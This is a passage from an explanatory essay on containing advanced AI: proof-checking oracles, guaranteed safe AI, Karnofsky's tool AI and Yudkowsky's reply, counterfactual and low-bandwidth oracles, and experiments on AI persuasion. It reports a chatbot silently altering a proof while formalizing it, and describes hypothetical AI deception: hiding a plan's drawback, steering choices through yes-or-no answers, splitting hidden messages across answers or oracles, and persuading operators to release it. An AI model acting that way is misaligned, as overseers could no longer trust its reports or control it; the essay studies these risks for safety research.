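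Finding a proof can be extremely hard, while checking one is easy. If a proof has 100 symbols from an alphabet of ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings to search, but a checker only has to read the right one once. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a 300-line checker for the Metamath proof system. A person can read all of its code, even if nobody can understand the proof or the AI that found it.

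In Alice's final system, people choose the theorem beforehand. The AI sends a proof to the checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof, so it cannot carry a hidden message. The AI also can't pass off a false theorem as true if the axioms are consistent and the checker has no faults. But people can't use the system for questions they can't state as an exact theorem, and they can't learn anything from reading the proof.

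The AI still has a little influence. A 1 is trustworthy, but a 0 might mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. Suppose researchers plan to build one design if a theorem is proved and another if it isn't. The AI can always steer them towards the second design by outputting a 0, but it can't steer them towards the first if the theorem is unprovable.

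### Why Bob calls it useless

Bob agrees that the complete system might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable. Bob dismisses this as one more contribution to a big pool, and Alice answers that the oracle might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

Bob replies that the oracle would do little to speed up the work of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, because most of that work is thinking up the theorems. He says its researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and when they do, they settle it within about a week. If the oracle had been available from the beginning, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's work would be ahead by only a week or a month.

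That is a good reason to doubt that the oracle would have helped MIRI. But it is one institute's experience with unusually abstract research, and other ways of making AI safer might need many proofs of statements people can already write down.

Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems itself, such as one showing the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors with the same goals. This makes Bob very worried, because even if the theorem is true and the proof valid, the framework could contain a trap that lets the AI, or a later one, take control. His examples include blackmail and "Pascal's Mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions. A checker would confirm the theorem without revealing why the AI chose it. Letting the AI propose theorems therefore gives it back many ways to influence how people design future AIs.

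A comment below the dialogue suggests that single-bit answers are more powerful than Bob allows. It compares the oracle to a good SAT solver, a program that works out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Suppose the conditions are that x or y is true, that x and z are not both true, and that y is false. You could ask whether there is a solution in which x is false. The answer is no, so x must be true. Two more questions show that y and z are both false, so you can get the whole solution from yes-or-no answers.

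The same method could recover a program one bit at a time. People would ask whether any program of a certain length begins with a given string and provably meets a given requirement. A million-bit program would take about a million questions. If people demanded a checked proof for every answer, yes or no, the AI could not choose among the possible programs. It could still refuse to answer, though, and the proofs might be impractically long. So even Alice's final system could design things for people, but its usefulness would depend on which requirements they can state exactly.

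### Proofs about programs and machines

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use such a prover to show that AI-written programs are safe before anyone runs them. Their plan relies on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false or do something provably impossible. Each program would come with a formal proof that it meets a stated requirement, an arrangement known as proof-carrying code. AI may write both the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof, and people would decide on the requirement with AI's help.

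This answers part of Bob's complaint, because people know in advance which theorems to prove. For each program, the theorem is that the program meets its requirement, and there are a great many programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the checks to hardware. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their plan, design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless, processors would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesizers and drones would also require safety proofs. The attack could fail at any of these stages.

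The proposal for AI chips is the most relevant to the larger problem. After nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, Tegmark and Omohundro would secure the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them, and they note that this could limit how fast frontier AI advances. The limit wouldn't have to depend on a definition of safe AI, because a chip could block any unlicensed job from exceeding a permitted number of operations. That would affect every developer who used those chips, which is the kind of change Bob was asking for.

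Such a lock would need a worldwide standard, though, and would do nothing about chips made without it. A theorem prover could help people build the locks and make an agreement easier to enforce, but someone would still have to persuade governments and manufacturers to agree. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, expect proofs to help with reaching agreement too, because rivals could check one another's AI systems against a shared requirement without much mutual trust. They compare this to nuclear treaties, several of which could be ratified largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

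Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They rely on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have only finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it.

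This claim holds for a mathematical description of a computer, but a real chip also gives off heat and radio waves and can be physically damaged. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Bob had the same worry about the transistors on the Moon. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to prove properties of the hardware too, and to add sensors that erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. But those proofs would also depend on a description of the hardware, and that description could be incomplete.

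### What people can and can't specify

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

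An electronic lock shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the lock should open only when somebody enters 4921.

- World model: the lock starts closed, and its state changes only when somebody enters a four-digit code.
- Specification: the lock stays closed for as long as nobody has entered 4921.
- Verifier: it checks a proof with two steps. The lock is closed at the start, and if it is closed and somebody enters any other code, the program leaves it closed. It therefore remains closed after any number of wrong codes.

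Testing could not establish this, because there are 9,999 wrong codes and almost 100 million pairs of them, and a hidden fault might appear only after a particular sequence of fifty. The proof covers every sequence of codes, but it doesn't cover a burglar with a drill, because the world model doesn't include one.

By contrast, whether a chatbot meets a requirement never to give harmful advice depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. Telling someone to take aspirin is usually fine, but it could kill a person with a severe allergy. To decide every case, the world model would have to cover people's bodies, intentions and much of the rest of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler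 substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work well in ordinary conversation but fail once a capable AI starts looking for ways around it.

Many useful requirements, like those for a lock, are easier to specify exactly than those for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time or outside a set area. AI could also translate old software into a safer programming language and prove that both versions behave alike. But an exact specification can still be wrong. For example, if people want a program that sorts a list of names but specify only that its output must be in alphabetical order, a program that always outputs an empty list will pass.

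### Is the world too complicated?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody could build an accurate enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Even a perfect proof therefore gives a weaker guarantee the longer the AI runs, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes verification again.

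Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if such planning is possible, accurate models of the world must be possible too. This shows that such models could exist, but not that people could understand them well enough to rely on them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. They propose that the verifier cover a range of things people might do, so that nobody has to predict what they will do. The broader that range, the fewer actions the AI can prove safe.

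Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine them. This is an advantage over judging an AI by tests alone, but the assumptions may still be false.

Another difficulty is that, in 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could do most of it, and they described a system much like Alice's. It would interact only with a formal theorem prover, train only on mathematics and computer science, and do nothing except add to a library of proven facts. It would know little about the outside world, so it would have less opportunity to seek power. Unlike Alice's oracle, it could develop new theories, so some of Bob's worry about an AI that picks its own theorems would apply to it.

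### Machine-made proofs in 2026

In 2023, the best system Tegmark and Omohundro could cite had proved 82.6 per cent of a library of theorems that people had already proved. By the autumn of 2026, there were claims that AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with arguments generated by the company's AI. The results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software can check proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI estimated finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its normal prices, or about $200 each.

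In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI gave a case in which they break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the work took the AI 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalize and verify it. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a test in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

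OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another fourteen. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof.

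By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Anyone can run the checker on the formalized results, but experts have to read the rest.

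The Navier-Stokes proof shows that a checker can confirm a theorem without confirming the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this fact that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but this factorization gives −1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. The checker therefore accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

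Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the written Navier-Stokes paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five and uses a somewhat different argument. They do not say whether the written proof is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

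Alice's oracle wouldn't have this problem, because nobody would read its proofs. But anyone who wants to certify an AI must translate requirements from ordinary language into a formal specification, and an AI might do that unfaithfully too. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. People can still check a particular translation, and a theorem's statement is often short enough to check by hand, but a full specification of how a powerful AI should behave would probably be much longer.

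People have so far learned less from the proofs than they might have hoped. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier-Stokes proof was correct but found it very hard to gain any understanding from it. For now, they have little more than the single bit that Alice's oracle would have given them. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed another major result, that the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, so outsiders could not check it.

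These systems are also very different from a sealed computer on the Moon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI researchers said that the model behind the company's gold-medal-level score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a general-purpose language model with very little training aimed at the contest. The same training system had also produced an AI agent. The ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of OpenAI's next major commercial model. For Navier-Stokes, the company used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A checker can protect people who rely on such a model's theorems, but it does nothing about what else the model can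 do.

OpenAI's models may also be choosing some of their own questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed certain problems in the October release. They doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of these problems, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model already has the freedom that alarmed Bob, though nothing suggests that it has used that freedom to mislead anyone.

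So far, this abundance of proofs has not visibly changed the larger problem of AI safety. The best-known results concern fluids, geometry, number theory and the limits of computation, and none of them shows that an advanced AI is safe. Some may have practical consequences for security. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data, among the fields in which OpenAI reported progress. OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve a form of SAT. However, an algorithm that is faster in theory can still be far too slow to use.

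Cheaper proofs matter more for guaranteed safe AI, because the labour of proving things was one of its main obstacles. A model that can solve research problems for a few hundred dollars might also prove that a login program lets nobody in without a password, or that a chip enforces a limit on computation. Mathematicians had already stated many of the problems that AI solved in 2026, but for a prover to help with AI safety, people will have to state what they want it to prove, build hardware that enforces the result and persuade other developers to use it.

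## Does a relevant AI have to act in the world?

Alice's oracle became safe only after she removed nearly everything people wanted from it. A milder restriction would let an AI give full answers, including complete plans, but only people would carry them out. If such an adviser could change the overall situation, developers might get most of the benefit of a very capable AI without giving it control of anything. Karnofsky proposed this approach in 2012, and Yudkowsky replied that it would be much less safe than it sounds.

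### Karnofsky's tool

The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part of Karnofsky's critique. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps, the first of which is the same for both:

- A *tool* calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then shows people that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives.
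- An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, displays a route but has no goal that would be served by tricking drivers into taking it. He thought nearly all software either works this way or easily could. Wherever programmers can separate a program's calculation from its action, they can have it report the result instead of acting on it.

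Karnofsky's tool differs from the oracles that Yudkowsky's organization had discussed, which had goals of their own and had to be confined. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goal that deception could serve. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to help so much in working out how to build a safe agent that it could make all earlier work on the problem obsolete.

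He also answered some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting more and let people decide. If developers used it to improve AI, they could stop after a set number of rounds and get a better tool. Some developers might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would use a theory of safe agents either. His proposed remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A safe tool therefore wouldn't solve the larger problem by itself, and would be relevant to it only if it helped bring about such measures.

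### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already argued against question-answering AI in 2008, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn, which methods to try and which of countless possible outputs to give as its answer. He thought people overlook this because telling somebody the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Karnofsky found the argument vague and said it didn't explain why advanced AI would be unlike ordinary software.

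Yudkowsky addressed the comparison with software in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that work out what the user wants, predict the outcome of every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch leaves out how the program would understand the user, predict the outcomes, find a good plan or explain it.

Finding a good plan is hard because no program can examine every possible action. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. People had to study the structure of the puzzle and invent new software, because intuition was not enough. An AI that plans better than humanity would have to do original research of this kind, so Yudkowsky expected it to look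 much more like an agent on the inside than on the outside.

An AI's plan is also hard to explain. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody would be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. The protection people get from approving such answers depends largely on how far they can check them.

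Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control in a skid without waiting for a person to approve. When human decisions are too slow or expensive, companies leave people out, so they have a strong economic reason to build agents.

He did not rule out a planning tool as the best strategy, but he thought its designers would need nearly the same skills as the designers of a safe agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much safety comes from having people approve an AI's suggestions.

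When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same question in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world when people carry it out, having the AI only state the plan is not a significant improvement over having the AI carry it out. If the AI's plans are too weak for that, he argued, it is "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning it makes no more difference than a rock would.

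Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the planning is the frightening part. But he thought an AI would have to be more intelligent for a bad plan to be fatal if people were the ones carrying it out, because the plan would have to be too complicated for them to notice where it leads. He considered it reasonably likely that this would keep people safe until AI is intelligent enough to make a pivotal act possible. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows that a powerful plan can be dangerous even when people carry it out, but not that every plan powerful enough to matter is too complicated for people to understand.

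### Two ways to score a plan

A tool that searches for the "best" action could have an incentive to deceive people if it picks the report that would have the best effects once they read it, rather than the plan that would work best if they carried it out.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI how to treat more patients. The numbers here are invented:

| Report | Extra patients if staff adopt the plan | Chance that they adopt it | Expected extra patients |
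|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described honestly | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Plan B, described honestly | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Plan A, with its main drawback hidden | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |

If the AI scores plans by the results they would have if adopted, it reports Plan A and has no reason to hide the drawback. If it instead scores reports by what happens after it displays them, it is an agent whose only possible action is to display text, and it hides the drawback.

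In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, expected a superintelligent tool's plans to consist of many innocent-looking steps, such as funding a particular laboratory or sending an email to a politician. People would depend on the tool's summary to know where the steps led. If the tool's goal were to produce a summary that people would later agree was good, the best plan might be to change their minds until they agreed.

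Armstrong found one difference between tools and agents. An agent could carry out a plan to kill everyone one at a time, but people following the same plan from a tool would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop. A tool that took this into account would never recommend that plan, but it would favour plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent.

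Several readers replied that he had turned the tool back into an agent. They argued that a tool can correctly report how a plan would score without being concerned with whether people adopt it. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* similarly points out that a program can choose excellent chess moves without trying to stop people from switching it off. In principle, an AI could also select ideas for their scientific value without considering their effects on the world. This is the hope behind proposals for AI that only predicts and explains.

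That would remove the motive to deceive, but an honest tool could still recommend a disastrous plan if people told it to maximize the wrong thing. Such a tool might also be hard to train, because developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards the systems for how readers react.

### Three claims about action

When people say that a relevant AI must act in the world, they may mean any of three things:

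- Somebody has to do something in the world to solve the larger problem.
- The AI itself has to do it.
- The AI has to be free to choose how.

Somebody almost certainly has to act, because an AI's answer doesn't change what other developers do if nobody uses it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems, so somebody has to influence people who would otherwise build dangerous AI. But the action could be ordinary, such as a government passing a law or a factory putting locks on its chips.

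The AI itself has to act only if people are too slow, too few or too clumsy to do the task. Engineers can build a vaccine factory from an AI's design, but they can't react in time to a cyberattack that lasts two seconds.

Writing the plan in advance doesn't always help. If you asked a chess program for complete instructions before a game, and your opponent had 30 possible replies on each turn, the instructions for just five turns would have to cover 30⁵, or about 24 million, sequences of replies. You would do much better to consult the program after every move.

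An AI that only gives advice couldn't plan an entire operation to shut down rival AI projects in advance, because the projects' owners would respond in unexpected ways. People would have to keep asking the AI what to do next, or its plan would have to include building another AI to make decisions on the spot. People would provide little protection if they had no time to think about each instruction, and they would have to make any second AI safe too. An adviser is more useful for tasks without an opponent, such as designing a brain scanner, because the task doesn't change while people work on it.

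Whether *the AI has to choose the method* is a separate matter from whether it acts:

| | People choose the method | The AI chooses the method |
|---|---|---|
| People carry it out | Engineers install a chip lock after a theorem prover has checked their design | Engineers build a device from plans they can't understand |
| The AI carries it out | An AI applies one approved correction to millions of programs | An AI stops rival projects in whatever way it thinks best |

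Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the right-hand column. A conversation in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same point, that the danger lies in the difficulty of searching for powerful plans that don't kill everyone, although people look for it in the AI that makes decisions and acts. An AI that never acts can therefore have far more freedom than one that changes millions of programs.

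It still matters who acts, since people can stop when something surprises them. But the most promising work for a relevant AI that only gives advice is in the top left of the table. There, people would already know what they wanted to do and need only a calculation, proof or design that they could check.

### How answers affect the world

Even if people carry out every action, an AI's answers can change what they do. Sometimes an answer causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose you ask an AI whether a healthy bank will fail this month, and the public sees its answer. If the answer is yes, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If the answer is no, they leave their money in the bank and it survives. Either answer would be correct, so rewarding the AI for accuracy doesn't favor the harmless one.

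*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* includes a darker example suggested by one of Yudkowsky's readers. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it tells him that he will certainly die soon. In despair, he kills himself, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease without any money being spent on treatment.

Very short answers can also have large effects. If people ask Alice's question, which of two policies is better, twenty times, and choose each new pair of policies based on the previous answer, they select one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, courses of action.

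Suppose that only one of those 1,048,576 courses leads to a hostile AI. People who made every choice by tossing a coin would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking it. But if they followed the advice of a misaligned AI that knew which course it was, they would take it every time, even if the AI never wrote a persuasive sentence or suggested a policy of its own.

People could reject answers that looked wrong. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each of the twenty bad answers, the AI would get all of them accepted only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). But many bad answers might look reasonable. An aligned oracle could use twenty answers to find the one good course among a million bad ones, provided that people had included it. This ability to select a course could make the oracle relevant, and would also make it dangerous if it were misaligned.

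The most direct way for an oracle to change the world is to design an agent. Bob had already warned Alice that this would make the oracle no easier to build safely. *Dreams of Friendliness* gives the extreme case of an oracle that can answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" To answer correctly, it would have to know what the right thing is, so its designers would already have solved most of the alignment problem. People could at least inspect and test the code before running it, though they might miss a flaw. Even a perfectly honest oracle would need trustworthy users. One reader of the essay imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked.

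### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described two oracles that would have no incentive to manipulate their readers. They assumed that an oracle could be superintelligent, that it could affect the outside world only through its answers, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

The *counterfactual oracle* predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. It works like this:

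1. People ask about something they can measure, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives a number.
2. In most cases, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.
3. Occasionally, a chance event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to find out the true value and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

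The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as S(F, o) = −(F − o)², that gives the highest average score for reporting the expected value of F.

Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20. If the oracle answers 15, it is wrong by 5 either way and scores −25. If it answers 10, it scores either 0 or −100, for an average of −50. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, the average rewards are −0.25 and −0.5, so 15 is still the better answer. The oracle can't improve its reward by manipulating anyone, because its answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it.

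Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network to test the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction for a company, it earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70 per cent of its fixed profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted one. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6.

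An oracle rewarded for correctly predicting what happens after people read its answer would do better to predict 10.5, because that prediction would make itself true (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases where its answer was erased before anyone read it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It was still wrong when people read its answers, because it predicted 6 and the company earned 7.8.

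This is a disadvantage for investors, but it suits a warning system, because people who ask how many serious AI accidents will happen next year want to know what to expect if they don't react. It also suits questions about things a forecast can't affect, such as earthquakes.

The oracle is less suited to inventing things. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people have to be ready to test it whenever an erasure happens. If they ask for the design of a new machine, somebody or something would have to build it without letting anyone see the design. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might adjust its prediction to account for people reading the second's answer.

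Most forecasts would not make this oracle relevant. Arbital's *Pivotal act* excludes contributions to a large pool of useful things, and a better forecast of accidents would usually be such a contribution. People could more ambitiously ask for the text of the best AI safety paper that will have been published in five years if nobody reads the oracle's answer. The design doesn't limit the length of an answer, so they could receive years of research at once.

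An oracle that predicts a future research paper might be relevant if the paper contained a solution to AI safety. But an automatic system would need a good way to compare the predicted paper with the real one. A hostile AI might also have written the best-looking paper by then, and if so, the oracle would reproduce it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, has to choose from a short list of answers that people have decided are safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or the names of companies.

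People who want to know which company's shares will do best next week can give the oracle the reward R = (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. With five companies, the oracle receives 1 for choosing the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Since people read the answer before the week begins, the oracle could name a company whose shares will rise because of the announcement. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on which answer is announced.

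The oracle must also pursue only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could also split a message between them. If each can send 32 different messages, together they can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, but people may have checked only the 32 individual messages. To prevent this, people have to check and reward one answer before they ask for the next. Alice could not do that with her twenty policy questions unless she could tell whether each policy had been a good choice before asking about the next pair.

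A funder could use the oracle to choose among research projects. The funder would pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder would only have to recognize a good project afterwards, not define one in advance.

This could make safety research more productive, but it would be relevant only if the list contained a project that could change the overall situation. Using the oracle to choose the world's policy on AI would be harder, because humanity can't try a second policy on another copy of the world for comparison, as the funder can with a second project. There would also be nobody left to give the oracle a low reward if it chose a fatal policy.

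In both designs, the reward rules make honesty the best policy for an AI whose only goal is the reward people have defined, but people still have to build an AI with that goal. If training accidentally produced an AI that cared about what happened after it shut down, it could have a reason to manipulate its readers.

### How easily words persuade people

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote in 2017 that it was unclear how easily an AI could manipulate people through its answers. The evidence on ordinary persuasion is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

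In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

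| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They had helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

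The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

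People who use an oracle could therefore make it less persuasive by limiting how much it writes and how fast. But even the slower AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so a limit would have to be much stricter to make its influence negligible.

The AI also persuaded people to give a little more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

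Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

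The experiments don't show that an AI could easily talk its operators into releasing it. The participants were paid volunteers who had little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. Operators would know that they were talking to an AI, and they could discuss its advice with one another. But they might talk to it every day for years, and it might be far more capable than the models in the experiments.

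An AI that only talks might also help with the larger problem by persuading governments to restrict dangerous AI. A temporary change of opinion could be enough if a legislature voted while it lasted, since a law can stay in force after its supporters lose interest. A treaty that needed public support for decades would be harder to sustain, and its opponents could use equally persuasive AI to argue against it.

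## How far can people check an AI's output before relying on it?

When an AI only gives answers, people can inspect each one before acting on it. How much this protects them depends on the subject. People can check a tic-tac-toe move by working through every possible reply, but they can't check a plan to change the world's AI policy that way. Yudkowsky explained the difference in terms of how rich a domain is and whether people can foresee what an AI might do in it.

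### From tic-tac-toe to a real room

A rich domain has too many strategies for people to search and no known rules that exclude the dangerous ones. An AI is cognitively containable if people can grasp the full range of strategies open to it, even if they can't tell which one it will pick.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses tic-tac-toe to show that people can contain a player far more intelligent than they are if the domain is narrow enough. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9!, or 362,880, different orders, and a computer can go through them all in a moment. A person who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw.

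Chess is too large to search in this way. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. The rules of chess still guarantee some things. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, however good the player is, and you can know this without predicting any of the player's moves.

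A game of chess in a real room has no such guarantees. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some other ways to win. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, switch the pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A computer might use its circuits as a radio to connect to a nearby wireless network. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs through random variation and selection, once produced a clock circuit that relied on transistors acting as a radio.

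Some physical connections give an AI no extra options. If you throw a pebble, its gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody can use that to steer the Moon. It is hard, however, to tell in advance which connections are harmless and which ones an AI could use.

An AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them, since it may just search where they don't look. An AI that knows facts people don't is harder to check. An eleventh-century builder could easily understand a plan to cool a house by running cool river water over the walls, but he would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it, because he would not know the physics that makes it work.

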